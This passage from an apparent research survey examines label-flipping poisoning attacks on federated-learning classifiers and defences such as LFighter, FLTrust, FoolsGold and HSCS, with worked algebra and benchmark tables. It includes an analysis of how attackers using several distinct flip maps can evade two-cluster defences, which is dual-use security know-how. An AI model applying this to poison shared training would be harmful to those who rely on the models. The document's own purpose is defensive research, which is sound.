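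Overall scores can hide the loss on the attacked class even when a defence is running. *GShield* reports the source class's recall alongside the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for single-pair flips with label skew ($\alpha=0.5$). On one network-traffic dataset, with 25% attackers and a coordinate-wise median, source recall was zero but the F1 score was still 0.71. With the GShield defence instead, the figures were 76.8% and 0.88. On a second network-traffic dataset, source recall was 54.0% with Krum and 83.7% with GShield, but the F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.975 and 0.981.

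These figures are noisy, though. With the trimmed mean on the first data set, source recall rose from 14.6% with 5% attackers to 76.0% with 10%, even though adding attackers should not improve recall.

### How could the harm spread?

Label flipping can also cause errors on untargeted classes, because they compete with the attacked ones in the softmax. Suppose that, for a blurry picture of a deer, a model trained on honest data outputs probabilities of 0.38 for deer, 0.36 for dog and 0.26 for cat, so it classifies the picture correctly. Suppose also that an attack labels 40% of the dogs in the training data as cats. If the model learns from the pooled data, 40% of the dog probability moves to cat, which leaves 0.38 for deer, 0.22 for dog and 0.40 for cat. The model then classifies the deer as a cat, although no client has mislabelled a deer.

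The same flip can also correct an error. Another deer image might start with probabilities of 0.45 for dog, 0.40 for deer and 0.15 for cat, so the clean model classifies it as a dog. After the flip, dog falls to 0.27 and cat rises to 0.33, so the model correctly classifies it as a deer. An untargeted class can therefore lose some images and gain others, which is another reason to expect gains and losses to cancel in the totals. With more pairs in the map, the probabilities shift for more of the classes that a deer might resemble, so both gains and losses should become more common.

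One-way flips also make the target label more common. In the earlier example with eight malicious clients among 20, dog→cat leaves 3,000 images labelled dog and 7,000 labelled cat in the training set. A model that can't distinguish whether an image shows a dog or a cat should therefore predict "cat". This may help explain why Tolpegin and colleagues found zero recall for dogs when 40% of clients were malicious, even though about 60% of the training dogs still had the right label.

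This over-prediction is greatest when many sources share one target. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the clients give every image the same label, and consider an image from another class to which a clean model gives probability $p$ for the true class and almost nothing for the target. On pooled data, the true class keeps $(1-\delta)p$ and the target receives about $\delta$, so the target wins if

$$p < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

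When 10% of clients are attackers, only images with $p$ below 0.11 are at risk, and at 40% the threshold rises to 0.67. With separate source-target pairs, each target takes probability from only one source.

The attack can also affect other classes through the layers before the output layer, which all classes share. The signal $v_s-v_t$ from a dog relabelled as a cat may lead training to weaken features that distinguish the two. If the model uses the same features to tell deer from horses, those classes lose accuracy too. With $K$ pairs whose signals are unrelated, and the same number of false labels per pair, the combined signal is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as long as with one pair. The attack would then tend to weaken more of the shared features, and fewer correct labels would remain to restore them.

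*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) removes this last route by freezing all but the output layer of a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with skewed data then trained that layer for 50 rounds, while attackers relabelled circles as donuts. The flip became effective only when attackers relabelled most of their circles. Overall accuracy then fell to 87.9%, from 97.6% without an attack. Circles make up a tenth of the test images, so losing nearly all of them would account for the whole drop, which Perifanis and Pavlidis also attribute to the attack itself. The other nine classes can have had little net loss. But the task was easy, and about 80% of the evaluation images had been used to train the original network, so few of them would be borderline cases like the blurry deer.

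Two studies of power-quality monitoring, in which a classifier identifies faults from electrical signals, give more evidence on single pairs. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025), attackers relabeled one of 17 types of signal, a voltage sag with harmonics, as normal. With 10% attackers, accuracy on that class fell from about 96% to nearly zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. The attackers also enlarged their updates to dominate the average, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary label flipping. The result for the other classes is more informative, because even this very strong single-pair attack did them little damage.

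Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found that attacking one source-target pair among five classes can damage the source class alone or other classes too. In their own attack, accuracy outside the source class stayed above 99%. At its most successful, the model labelled every source signal as the target class and all other signals correctly. They also ran an earlier attack, PoisonGAN, for comparison. In its one successful setting, the model labelled most test signals as the target class, and accuracy outside the source class fell from 80% to 50% before settling at around 60%. Zhang and Sikdar attribute this wider damage to PoisonGAN training its malicious models on a single class. The PoisonGAN result is direct evidence that over-predicting the target class can harm classes outside the flip map, but both attacks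 used generated data and manipulated updates as well as false labels.

The size of that harm is less certain. The reported "main accuracy" includes the target class, whose recall should rise, so it may understate losses on the untargeted classes. For one setting, the reported accuracy is 82.7% outside the source class and 91.9% overall. Both figures can be correct only if the source class makes up more than half of the test data, which is unlikely because it is described as smaller than the target class.

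### Where do the errors go when every class is attacked?

The five swaps in the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues leave no class untargeted, but the results still show how often the model mistakes an image for its class's swap partner and how often for an unrelated class. The attack success rate here is the share of all test images that receive their partner's label. Subtracting both this rate and the accuracy from 100% gives the share of images misclassified as a class outside the pair.

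The table compares undefended FedAvg with the AntiFLipper defence. The last column shows how often the model chooses the right class when it places an image in the right pair.

| Data and training | Correct | Partner's label | Other errors | Correct within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, skewed, FedAvg | 44.2% | 32.8% | 23.0% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, skewed, AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 3.2% | 24.8% | 96% |
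| CIFAR-10, IID, FedAvg | 42.1% | 36.4% | 21.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, skewed, FedAvg | 49.8% | 48.9% | 1.3% | 50% |
| MNIST, IID, FedAvg | 49.6% | 49.2% | 1.2% | 50% |

On skewed CIFAR-10, the undefended model is 27.8 points less accurate than the defended one. The loss comes from errors that follow the flip map, which are 29.6 points higher, while other errors are slightly lower. The undefended model still places 77% of images in the right pair of classes, such as cat and bird, compared with 75% for the defended model, but it often picks the wrong class within the pair.

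A swap keeps each image's label within its pair, so even a malicious client's labels correctly teach the model to separate cats and birds from ships and trucks. The defended run loses that information when it excludes the attackers, which may explain its slightly higher rate of other errors. A cycle or a one-way map would not preserve the pairs and could produce a different split, so these results do not show that label flipping in general leaves the shared features intact.

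Weaker versions of the attack show the same pattern. The next table covers undefended training on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=1$. The false-label share is the fraction of clients that are malicious times the fraction of labels those clients flip. FedAvg weights all clients equally in these runs.

| Malicious clients | Labels each one flips | False-label share | Accuracy | Partner's label | Other errors |
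|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 10% | 74.3% | – | – |
| 40% | a quarter | 10% | 73.6% | 3.7% | 22.7% |
| 40% | half | 20% | 71.9% | 5.0% | 23.1% |
| 30% | all | 30% | 61.0% | – | – |
| 40% | all | 40% | 44.2% | 32.8% | 23.0% |

Other errors stay at about 23% regardless of the attack's strength. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply. It drops by about 2 points when the share of false labels rises from 10% to 20%, and by 17 points when the share rises from 30% to 40%. The two rows with a 10% share have nearly the same accuracy, although one has four times as many malicious clients. The total number of false labels seems to matter more for accuracy than the number of clients supplying them, at least when the attack is this weak.

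Strong label skew makes the losses harder to attribute to the attack. At $\alpha=0.1$, undefended accuracy was 57.6% without attackers and 43.8% with 40% attackers, but the standard deviation over three seeds was about 9 points in both cases. Under attack, the model gave 18.7% of test images their partner class's label and 37.5% some other wrong label. Most of the other errors probably come from the skew, since the model misclassified 42.4% of images even without an attack.

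### Why does accuracy on MNIST fall to 50%?

In the MNIST experiments, 60% of the clients label every digit correctly. The model almost always narrows an image down to the right pair of digits, but it does no better than chance at choosing between them. If the clients' data were pooled, the true digit would lead its partner by 0.6 to 0.4, as in the earlier example with dogs and cats, so accuracy would be close to 99%.

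Averaging separately trained models doesn't obviously change this. A model can fit swapped labels just by exchanging the two matching rows of its output layer, so when the data are IID, a malicious client's training is the same as an honest client's with those rows exchanged. If a model cannot tell the two digits in a pair apart, honest clients push it towards the true labels and attackers push it equally hard the other way. There are more honest clients, so the average update should favour the true labels, and the model's accuracy on the pair should not stay at 50%.

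As the model improves, the attackers' errors grow and the honest clients' errors shrink. In a single training step, the two groups' effects cancel when the true digit has a probability of 0.6, because the honest clients' share times their error is then $0.6\times0.4$ and the attackers' is $0.4\times0.6$. The model still predicts the true digit at that point, but by a narrow margin, so differences between clients or between training batches could reverse many predictions. However, these differences would have to cancel the honest majority's advantage almost exactly, and more completely on MNIST than on the harder CIFAR-10.

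Rahman and colleagues don't explain this result. Recall for each digit would narrow down the possible explanations. If the model always predicted the same digit in each pair, such as 1 for every 0 and 1, recall would be near 100% for that digit and near zero for the other. Overall accuracy would then be between about 48% and 52%, depending on which digits it predicted. If its predictions within each pair were close to random, both recalls would be near 50%. The model might also alternate between true and swapped labels from round to round, which the average over the last ten rounds would hide.

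### Many classes relabelled as one

Alsabaan and colleagues also tested two attacks that relabel every class. Both tests used ten clients with IID data and a FedAvg server, and the attackers did not enlarge their updates. When 40% of the clients gave their signals random labels, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 89.9%. When they labelled every signal as normal, it fell from 95.7% to 42.7%.

The pooled-data argument accounts for some of this difference, since random labels give each wrong class only two or three per cent, while a single target receives the full 40%. The decline also speeds up, consistent with the formula. Accuracy was 93.3% with 10% attackers, 85.9% with 20%, 82.1% with 30% and 42.7% with 40%. However, under the formula only images or signals with $p$ below 0.67 are at risk, and a classifier with 96% accuracy is probably more confident than that about most signals. The collapse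 at 40% is therefore larger than over-prediction alone would explain. Training the attackers only on unusual signals may also have contributed, so the comparison with random labels doesn't isolate the effect of the flip map.

When a single attacker combined the all-normal labels with an enlarged update, accuracy fell to 5.88%, or one in 17, which is what a model would get by giving every signal the same label. If that label was "normal", as the attack intended, normal signals had 100% recall but only about 6% precision, and every other class had zero recall. This attack is model poisoning, but it shows why a server should not treat high recall for one class as evidence that the model is working properly.

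These attacks also target every class, as do the label shifts tested by Elgharieb and colleagues and in *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning*. Ma, Zhao and Tian (2025), in *A defense method against multi-label poisoning attacks in federated learning*, tested multi-target flips on two image data sets and two network traffic data sets. They summarise their results by accuracy and robustness, without separating the attacked classes from the rest.

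Maps that attack every class are popular because they do a lot of damage, but they leave no untargeted classes on which to measure spillover. With ten classes, $K$ separate pairs leave $10-2K$ untargeted. If the harm to each untargeted class grew in proportion to $K$, the total would be proportional to $K(10-2K)$, which is 8 for one pair, 12 for two or three, 8 for four and zero for five. Spillover would then be easiest to detect with two or three pairs, which none of these experiments tests.

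## Can the server find the attackers by examining the output layer?

The server can find the attackers this way if the data are IID and the attackers share a flip map. Defences that cluster clients by a few rows of the output layer have separated attackers from honest clients completely, even with all ten classes flipped. With label skew, the same approach missed more than half of the attackers on CIFAR-10, though it isn't clear whether skew alone was responsible. Attackers with different flip maps may not form a single group, which is a problem for defences that divide clients into two groups.

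### One class at a time

The defence by Tolpegin and colleagues examines the output-layer row for one class that the server suspects is under attack. In each round, the server subtracts the new shared model from each client's model and keeps only the parameters in that row. It collects these differences over many rounds, rescales them, reduces each to two numbers with principal component analysis, and plots the results. The server doesn't need to know the target class, because relabelled dog images disturb the dog row whatever their false label. If the server doesn't know the source class either, it repeats the analysis for every class.

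In single-pair experiments with IID data, malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster when 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of the 50 clients were attackers. At 2% there was only one attacker, so the cluster consisted of one client's updates from different rounds. With five clients per round, that client would have taken part in about 19 of the 190 rounds plotted, and each of those rounds would have shown only one unusual point.

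The clusters stayed apart even though the model kept changing over those rounds. The subtraction probably helps, since the new shared model is the average of that round's clients and subtracting it removes any movement they share.

However, the output is a plot that someone has to judge by eye, and Tolpegin and colleagues give no detection or false-positive rates. Repeating the analysis for ten classes also makes false alarms more likely. If an honest client had a 5% chance of standing out in any one row, independently of the others, about 40% of honest clients would stand out in at least one. Because every flip disturbs at least two rows, the server could exclude only clients that stand out in two or more, which would lower the figure to about 9%.

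Multi-target flips shouldn't make this row-by-row analysis harder. In the one-step algebra, relabelling every dog as a cat shifts the dog row by the same amount, however the client labels its ships and trucks. Label skew is a bigger problem, because it makes honest clients' dog rows differ according to how many dog examples they hold.

### Two rows and two clusters

LFighter, the defence proposed in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, replaces the visual judgement with an automatic rule. For IID or moderately skewed data, the server does the following in each round:

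1. It calculates the length of each output-layer row in every client's gradient and adds up the lengths over all clients.
2. It takes the two rows with the largest totals as the likely source and target classes.
3. It extracts those two rows from each client's gradient and divides the clients into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each client to the nearer of two cluster centres.
4. It scores both clusters, excludes the one with the lower score and averages the remaining updates with FedAvg.

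For a cluster $C$ among $n$ clients, the score is

$$\frac{|C|}{n}\times\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\max_{j\in C}\theta_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\max_{j\in C}\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the extracted gradients of clients $i$ and $j$. The first factor is the cluster's share of the clients, and the second measures how widely its members' gradients spread. A small or tightly packed cluster therefore gets a low score.

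Suppose eight attackers have an average largest angle of 50° and twelve honest clients have one of 80°. Their scores are 20 and 48, so the server excludes the attackers. With ten clients in each cluster, the scores are 25 and 40, and the server still identifies the attackers by their greater similarity.

The rule excludes a cluster in every round, even if no client is malicious. A cluster of one client always scores zero under the published procedure, because the only angle to measure is between the client's gradient and itself. If label skew makes one honest client very unusual, k-means may isolate it, and the server would then exclude that client and keep every attacker.

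The paper has a separate procedure for clients that each hold only one class, using HDBSCAN, a clustering method that determines the number of clusters itself. If two clusters have their largest gradient in the same row, the server excludes the smaller one, along with any client that fits no cluster. In a single-pair test on MNIST, four of the ten clients holding 7s labelled them as 1s, and the defence excluded no honest clients. A multi-target map would spread the attackers over several classes, and for the defence to work, each group would have to be smaller than the honest group for its target class.

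All the experiments in the LFighter paper use single-pair flips, with up to 50% attackers. On IID CIFAR-10 data, where attackers labelled dogs as cats, the defence excluded every attacker, even at 50%. The paper also reports that the defence remained robust at $\alpha=1$, but gives no table of detection rates.

### How much of a five-pair flip do two rows contain?

With five pairs, LFighter still extracts only two rows. The table compares the shift in those rows with the shift in the whole output layer, using the one-step algebra. It assumes that the client has ten balanced classes, that the cosine between any two class means is 0.5, and that the server picks the rows that shift most. As before, $m$ is the length of a class's mean activation.

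| Flip map | Rows affected | Shift in two rows | Shift in all ten rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 0.141m | 0.141m |
| Three one-way pairs | 6 | 0.141m | 0.245m |
| Five one-way pairs | 10 | 0.141m | 0.316m |
| Five one-way pairs, 2% of the data each | 10 | 0.028m | 0.063m |
| Five mutual swaps | 10 | 0.141m | 0.316m |
| Five sources to one target | 6 | 0.400m | 0.447m |

When an attack swaps five full pairs of classes, the two rows that LFighter selects contain only a fifth of the squared length of the trace, but that is as much as an attack on a single pair leaves in total. The two rows don't have to belong to the same pair. In the map that Rahman and colleagues use, cats swap with birds and dogs with deer, so if LFighter selects the cat and dog rows, both still shift.

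When an attack affects every class, the other eight rows hold evidence that LFighter doesn't use. If honest clients varied equally and independently in every row, clustering on all ten would place the two groups about 2.2 times as far apart relative to that variation. Selecting two rows suits the single-pair flip that LFighter was designed for, because the other eight would add variation without any direct trace of the attack.

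Examining only two rows also makes the server more vulnerable to an attack that spreads a fixed number of false labels over more pairs. Going from one pair to five reduces the shift in the two rows to a fifth of its original size, but the shift in the whole layer only to about 45%. With fewer than five pairs, the server may also select the wrong rows. Three separate pairs leave four of the ten rows without false labels, and one of those could have the largest gradients because its class is hard to recognise.

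Ma and colleagues designed their 2025 defence specifically for multi-target flips. It clusters clients by the gradients of output-layer neurons and combines several metrics to identify the malicious ones. Combining metrics makes sense because any single one can fail. Cluster size, for example, helps little when attackers make up almost half of the clients.

They report better accuracy and robustness than existing defences on all four of their data sets, especially with many attackers. This is the most relevant claimed success against multi-target flips, but better accuracy doesn't show how many attackers the defence excludes. Rahman and colleagues don't include the method in their benchmark. The image data sets used to test it, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, are both easier than CIFAR-10, where LFighter has most trouble.

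### Attackers with different flip maps

LFighter relies on attackers having similar gradients, but they may not if they use different label maps. Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious and work in four teams of two. The first team labels 0s as 1s, the second labels 2s as 3s, the third labels 4s as 5s, and the fourth labels 6s as 7s.

If LFighter selects the rows for 2 and 3, only the second team's false labels directly affect those rows. The other six attackers train on correctly labelled 2s and 3s, so they look much like honest clients there. The server therefore excludes at most two of the eight attackers. LFighter repeats its analysis from scratch each round, so in the next round it might select the rows for 4 and 5, exclude the third team and let the second back in.

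Clustering on the whole output layer doesn't solve this. With full flips, each team's gradient is $0.141m$ from the honest clients' in the first step. The teams affect separate rows, so their shifts are at right angles and the teams are $0.2m$ apart. Every attacker is therefore closer to the honest clients than to the other teams.

K-means searches for the division with the smallest total squared distance between clients and their cluster centres. If the clients don't differ in any other way, that total is 5.33 times the square of $0.141m$ when one team has its own cluster, and 6 times when all eight attackers share one cluster. So the best division into two clusters isolates one team and leaves the other six attackers with the honest clients. More clusters could separate all four teams, but the server would then have to decide which small groups are malicious, and honest clients may also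 form small groups under label skew.

This way of hiding also weakens the attack, because each pair of classes has only two attackers, or 10% of the clients. In tests by Tolpegin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, single-pair flips by that share of clients lowered the source class's recall by about six points.

Label skew can have a similar effect even if all attackers share a map. An attacker with many dog images and no ship images changes the output layer differently from one with the reverse. A defence designed for one cluster of attackers may then face several, even if the attackers didn't plan it.

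FoolsGold penalises a client that closely matches even one other client, so it can catch attackers who don't form a single cluster. For deep networks, it compares clients only in the output layer. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* tests it on several teams of five fake clients, where each team has a different, non-overlapping source–target pair. (The paper gives the number of teams as five in a table and two in the text.) In another test, five clients labelled five kinds of network attack as normal traffic. The paper reports that FoolsGold prevented most of the attacks tested, including the one on network traffic. But if every attacker used a different label map, FoolsGold would probably miss them, just as it misses a lone attacker.

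Those tests favoured FoolsGold because each honest client held a different class, which made honest updates very dissimilar. Results with IID data conflict. In the 2018 paper, a single-pair flip on MNIST had success rates below 1%, but in the LFighter paper the same kind of attack succeeded almost every time, because FoolsGold penalised honest clients for resembling each other. The amount of training may explain the difference. Clients in the 2018 tests mostly sent an update after one small batch, which leaves a lot of random variation between updates, whereas those in the LFighter tests trained for three epochs, which averages out much of that variation.

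### LFighter against five swaps

Rahman and colleagues also ran LFighter in their benchmark, against the same five swaps and 40% attackers as the distance-based defences.

| Data | Labels each attacker flips | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, LFighter | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | all | 42.1% | 73.2 ± 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | all | 44.2% | 59.0 ± 13.3% | 46% | 8% |
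| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | half | 71.9% | 70.4 ± 0.9% | 46% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | a quarter | 73.6% | 72.3 ± 1.5% | 17% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | all | 43.8% | 41.6 ± 11.5% | 21% | 28% |
| MNIST, IID | all | 49.6% | 98.7 ± 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST, $\alpha=1$ | all | 49.8% | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 85% | 0% |

With IID data, LFighter perfectly separates attackers from honest clients, which is consistent with the algebra. Affecting all ten classes is therefore not enough for a multi-target flip to defeat a two-row defence.

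With moderate skew on CIFAR-10, it finds only 11 of the 24 attackers across the three runs and excludes 3 of the 36 honest clients. Attackers then make up about 28% of the clients it keeps. Average accuracy is 59.0%, close to the 61.0% that undefended training reaches with 30% attackers.

As with Multi-Krum, the runs behind the average differ widely. At least one must have ended at around 51% or lower and at least one at about 67% or higher. On MNIST, LFighter misses about six of the 40 attackers, but they make up only 9% of the clients it keeps, and accuracy barely drops.

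When each attacker flips only half of its labels, LFighter still finds 11 of 24, the same number as with full flips. If a weak signal were the main reason for its failures, it should have found fewer when the signal was halved. The way skew divides the classes among clients may matter more, although the equal totals could be a coincidence.

When attackers flip a quarter of the labels, the signal seems to become too weak to identify them. LFighter excludes 17% of attackers and 14% of honest clients, little better than choosing at random. Under strong skew, it excludes a larger share of honest clients than of attackers. At both levels of partial flipping, LFighter ends with slightly lower average accuracy than undefended training.

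The 46% for full flips covers only the final round, and LFighter makes a new decision every round, so the figure is an imprecise measure of its ability. In a separate test at $\alpha=1$, with a random half of the clients taking part in each round, LFighter excluded 84% of the participating attackers and 13% of the participating honest clients over the last ten rounds. Average accuracy was 63.6%. The two tests differ in participation and in how they count detections, so the higher rate doesn't mean that sampling clients helps.

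### Is the number of pairs or the skew to blame?

LFighter fails on skewed data in this benchmark, but all the benchmark's attacks use five label swaps. The single-pair results in the LFighter paper are the natural comparison, because that paper's CIFAR-10 set-up is almost the same and includes skewed data with $\alpha=1$.

The LFighter paper reports how much accuracy on dogs varied during training (the standard deviation over rounds divided by the mean) rather than detection rates. With 40% attackers, this was 0.15 for LFighter and 0.28 for undefended FedAvg. Without attackers, it was 0.14 for both. If LFighter had often missed half of the attackers, accuracy on dogs should have varied more. LFighter therefore appears to have handled one pair of classes at the same level of skew where it later failed on five swaps.

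That comparison is only weak evidence that the number of pairs explains the difference. Rahman and colleagues' results vary so much from run to run that a favourable division of the data could explain it instead. Their attackers also flip ten times as many labels as a dog→cat attacker with balanced classes.

The same pair of papers gives the opposite result for Multi-Krum on IID data. When 40% of clients labelled dogs as cats, accuracy on dogs under Multi-Krum had a standard deviation larger than its mean, so the defence was unreliable. It found every attacker when they made five swaps. More full flips make the attack's trace larger across the whole output layer but not in any two rows, so a multi-target flip may be easier to detect than a single-pair flip for a defence that compares whole updates, but no easier for LFighter.

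*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a controlled comparison, testing both a single-pair flip and a flip from three source classes to one target. Its defence, MUD-HoG, which doesn't focus on the output layer, first removes clients that appear to tamper with their updates directly. It then sums each remaining client's updates over all previous rounds, divides the clients into two clusters and excludes the smaller one.

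The experiments used 40 clients with skewed data ($\alpha=0.9$). In the setting for which detection figures are reported, five clients flipped labels, six others tampered with their updates, and three honest clients had poor-quality data. On MNIST, MUD-HoG first detected the single-pair attackers in round 5 and the three-source attackers in round 4, the earliest round possible. On Fashion-MNIST, it first detected both kinds in round 6. The detection ratios imply that it flagged every label flipper in all later rounds.

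Attacking three classes didn't help these attackers hide, and on MNIST the server found them one round sooner. This fits the algebra for full flips, particularly since all three source classes shift the same target row. But both data sets are fairly easy, the label flippers were few, and they all used the same map. MUD-HoG could fail against attackers with different maps, because it too divides clients into only two clusters.

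*SecDefender* (Visaggio, 2025) also varied the number of flipped labels, from one to three, in tests on six data sets with both IID and non-IID data. Its main result is an improvement of more than 65% in source-class recall over existing approaches. That figure doesn't separate the three kinds of attack, so it can't show whether flipping more labels makes attackers harder to find.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for LFighter's failures by running the test suggested earlier for distance-based defences, with one, three and five pairs, using swaps on the benchmark's own data divisions. If LFighter also found about half of the attackers with one swap at $\alpha=1$, skew would be the likely cause. If it found nearly all of them with one swap but only half with five, the number of pairs would matter too. Repeating the five-swap test with all ten rows would then show whether LFighter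 fails because it selects only two rows. The test should use more than three divisions of the data, because LFighter's results vary so much, and should count detections in every round.

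## Can client reports or trusted data reveal the attackers?

Label skew makes it hard to find attackers by comparing updates with each other, because honest updates also differ greatly. The server can instead judge updates using its own correctly labelled examples, if it has any, or clients' reports of how well the shared model fits their data. In the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, a defence that combines client reports with a check on updates detected every attacker under moderate skew, but under strong skew it missed nearly all the attackers who falsified their reports. Another defence, which uses correctly labelled server data, rejected honest clients in every setting.

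### A reference update from clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, clean *root set*, by default of 100 examples. In each round the server trains the current shared model on the root set, as a client would, and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. It gives client $i$ a trust score that depends on the angle between the client's update and the reference:

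$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\big).$$

It then scales each update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them in proportion to trust:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

An update that points more than 90° away from the reference gets no weight. When Cao and colleagues removed this cut-off in a test on skewed MNIST, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% without attackers and to 90% under label flipping. The clients' data also matter, because a model trained on the root set alone had an error rate of 21%.

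The label-flipping test of FLTrust is multi-target. On ten-class data it makes the same five swaps as Peng and colleagues (label $b$ becomes $9-b$), and it also reverses the order of the labels on the other data sets. With 20% attackers on skewed CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate stayed at 18%, while FedAvg's rose from 16% to 21%. On activity data from the phones of 30 real users, FedAvg's error rate rose from 3% to 17%, while FLTrust's stayed at 4%. But on images of tissue samples, both methods had a 12% error rate under attack.

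### Where would the clean data come from?

A hundred examples take little work to label if someone can collect them. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard app to create such a set for next-word prediction. *SpectralKrum* (2025) objects that a server coordinating many devices often has no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the privacy that motivates federated learning. This depends on the system, since a company that has already trained a model centrally may have data left over. Perifanis and Pavlidis used 1,000 sketches from their central training stage as a root set, and FLTrust cut the success rate of their single-pair flip from 12.6% to 0.8%.

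It gave no protection when every client was malicious, because the formula divides by total trust. Only relative trust matters, so attackers with uniformly low positive scores still determine the whole average.

The root set also has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues varied the share of the root set that came from a single class. Under the five swaps on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 20% when that share was 40%, 24% when it was 60%, and 90% when it was 80%. At 80%, the error rate was just as high without an attack, so the biased root set alone had ruined the training. The decline was more gradual in *XFED* (2026), where FLTrust's accuracy on shopping records without attackers fell from 73.9% to 60.2% as the share rose from 10% to 90%. A root set of employees' typing could be biased in ways harder to notice than a surplus of one class.

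### How many honest clients does FLTrust reject?

Rahman and colleagues gave FLTrust 100 clean examples, balanced across the classes, and tested it against an attack in which 40% of clients made five label swaps. They ran both the reference code, which rescales batch-normalisation statistics along with the model weights, and a corrected version that rescales only the model weights. The last two columns count the clients to which FLTrust gave zero weight in the final round.

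| Data | Version | Accuracy | Attackers rejected | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | reference | 63.1 ± 0.3% | 79% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | corrected | 63.9 ± 2.3% | 38% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | reference | 69.2 ± 1.1% | 92% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | corrected | 57.8 ± 1.2% | 29% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | reference | 39.3 ± 6.5% | 58% | 53% |
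| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | corrected | 37.8 ± 8.3% | 42% | 17% |
| MNIST, IID | both | 97.5 ± 0.1% | 99% | 50% |
| MNIST, $\alpha=1$ | both | 97.2 ± 0.1% | 98% | 66% |

The reference version has the best accuracy of any existing defence on moderately skewed CIFAR-10, but its training loss became infinite or undefined in some rounds of all three runs. The corrected version avoids this but rejects a larger share of honest clients than of attackers. Clean data didn't help in the IID setting, which should be the easiest. Both versions were about nine percentage points less accurate there than Multi-Krum, which reached 72.9%.

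The 50% figures for IID data suggest that honest updates were almost at right angles to the reference, since chance would then put about half of them beyond 90°. A hundred trusted examples may give no clear direction late in training, when the model already fits them. The amount of local training may matter too, since clients in the original FLTrust tests trained on one batch per round, while those in the benchmark make three passes through their data.

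FLTrust scores clients again each round, so a client it rejects in the last round may have contributed to earlier rounds. That probably explains how it reached 97% accuracy on MNIST while rejecting two-thirds of the honest clients.

### Scoring clients class by class

An overall comparison can miss a client that does badly on only one or two classes. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests each client's model separately on every class. The method, HSCS, sets each class's risk to one minus the shared model's accuracy on that class. A client's score is the sum of its accuracies on the classes, each multiplied by the risk for that class.

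In the paper's example with three classes, the shared model's accuracies are 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57, so the risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. One client's model has accuracies of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65, and another's has 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97. Both average 0.73, but their scores are 1.19 and 1.09, because the second client's model does poorly on the class where the shared model is least accurate. The server ranks clients by score and averages only the top clients' models. It has to know roughly how many attackers there are to decide how many clients to include.

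HSCS needs much more clean data than FLTrust. Li and colleagues use an evaluation set equal to 5% of the training data, or 3,000 images for MNIST.

Most of Li and colleagues' tests use a single source-target pair, but in one test on Fashion-MNIST, five of 20 clients labelled both T-shirts and trousers as bags. With strongly skewed data, HSCS reached 77.2% accuracy, Krum 72.7% and FLTrust 59.3%. Unlike most multi-target experiments, this one has separate figures for each class. HSCS recognised 83% of T-shirts and 91% of trousers, compared with 77% and 92% for FedAvg on IID data without attackers, so the attacked classes lost little or nothing. It recognised only 25% of shirts, an untargeted class, compared with FedAvg's 40%. The flip may not have caused this, because HSCS recognised only 23% of shirts in a single-pair test with slightly less skew. Li and colleagues don't give class figures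 for undefended training under this attack, so the damage it would have done without a defence is unknown.

If an attack swaps all ten classes, every class becomes risky and the weighting makes little difference. But the attackers' models would do badly on every class, so even an unweighted average should rank those models low.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, judge each client only by its model's loss on the server's trusted data. The server divides the losses into a low and a high group and averages the models in the low group. It doesn't need to know how many clients are attackers, and the method can work even if most of them are. In tests with ten clients, IID data and five label swaps, the method outperformed averaging, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Label skew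 would be a harder test, because an honest client without some of the classes could have a high loss on balanced data.

### Trusted rounds instead of trusted data

The GShield defence needs no clean data but assumes that no client is malicious in the first rounds. During these "safe rounds", the server compares clients' output-layer gradients by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters and keeps the denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster. In later rounds, the server accepts a client only if that client's similarity is within a set number of standard deviations of the recorded mean.

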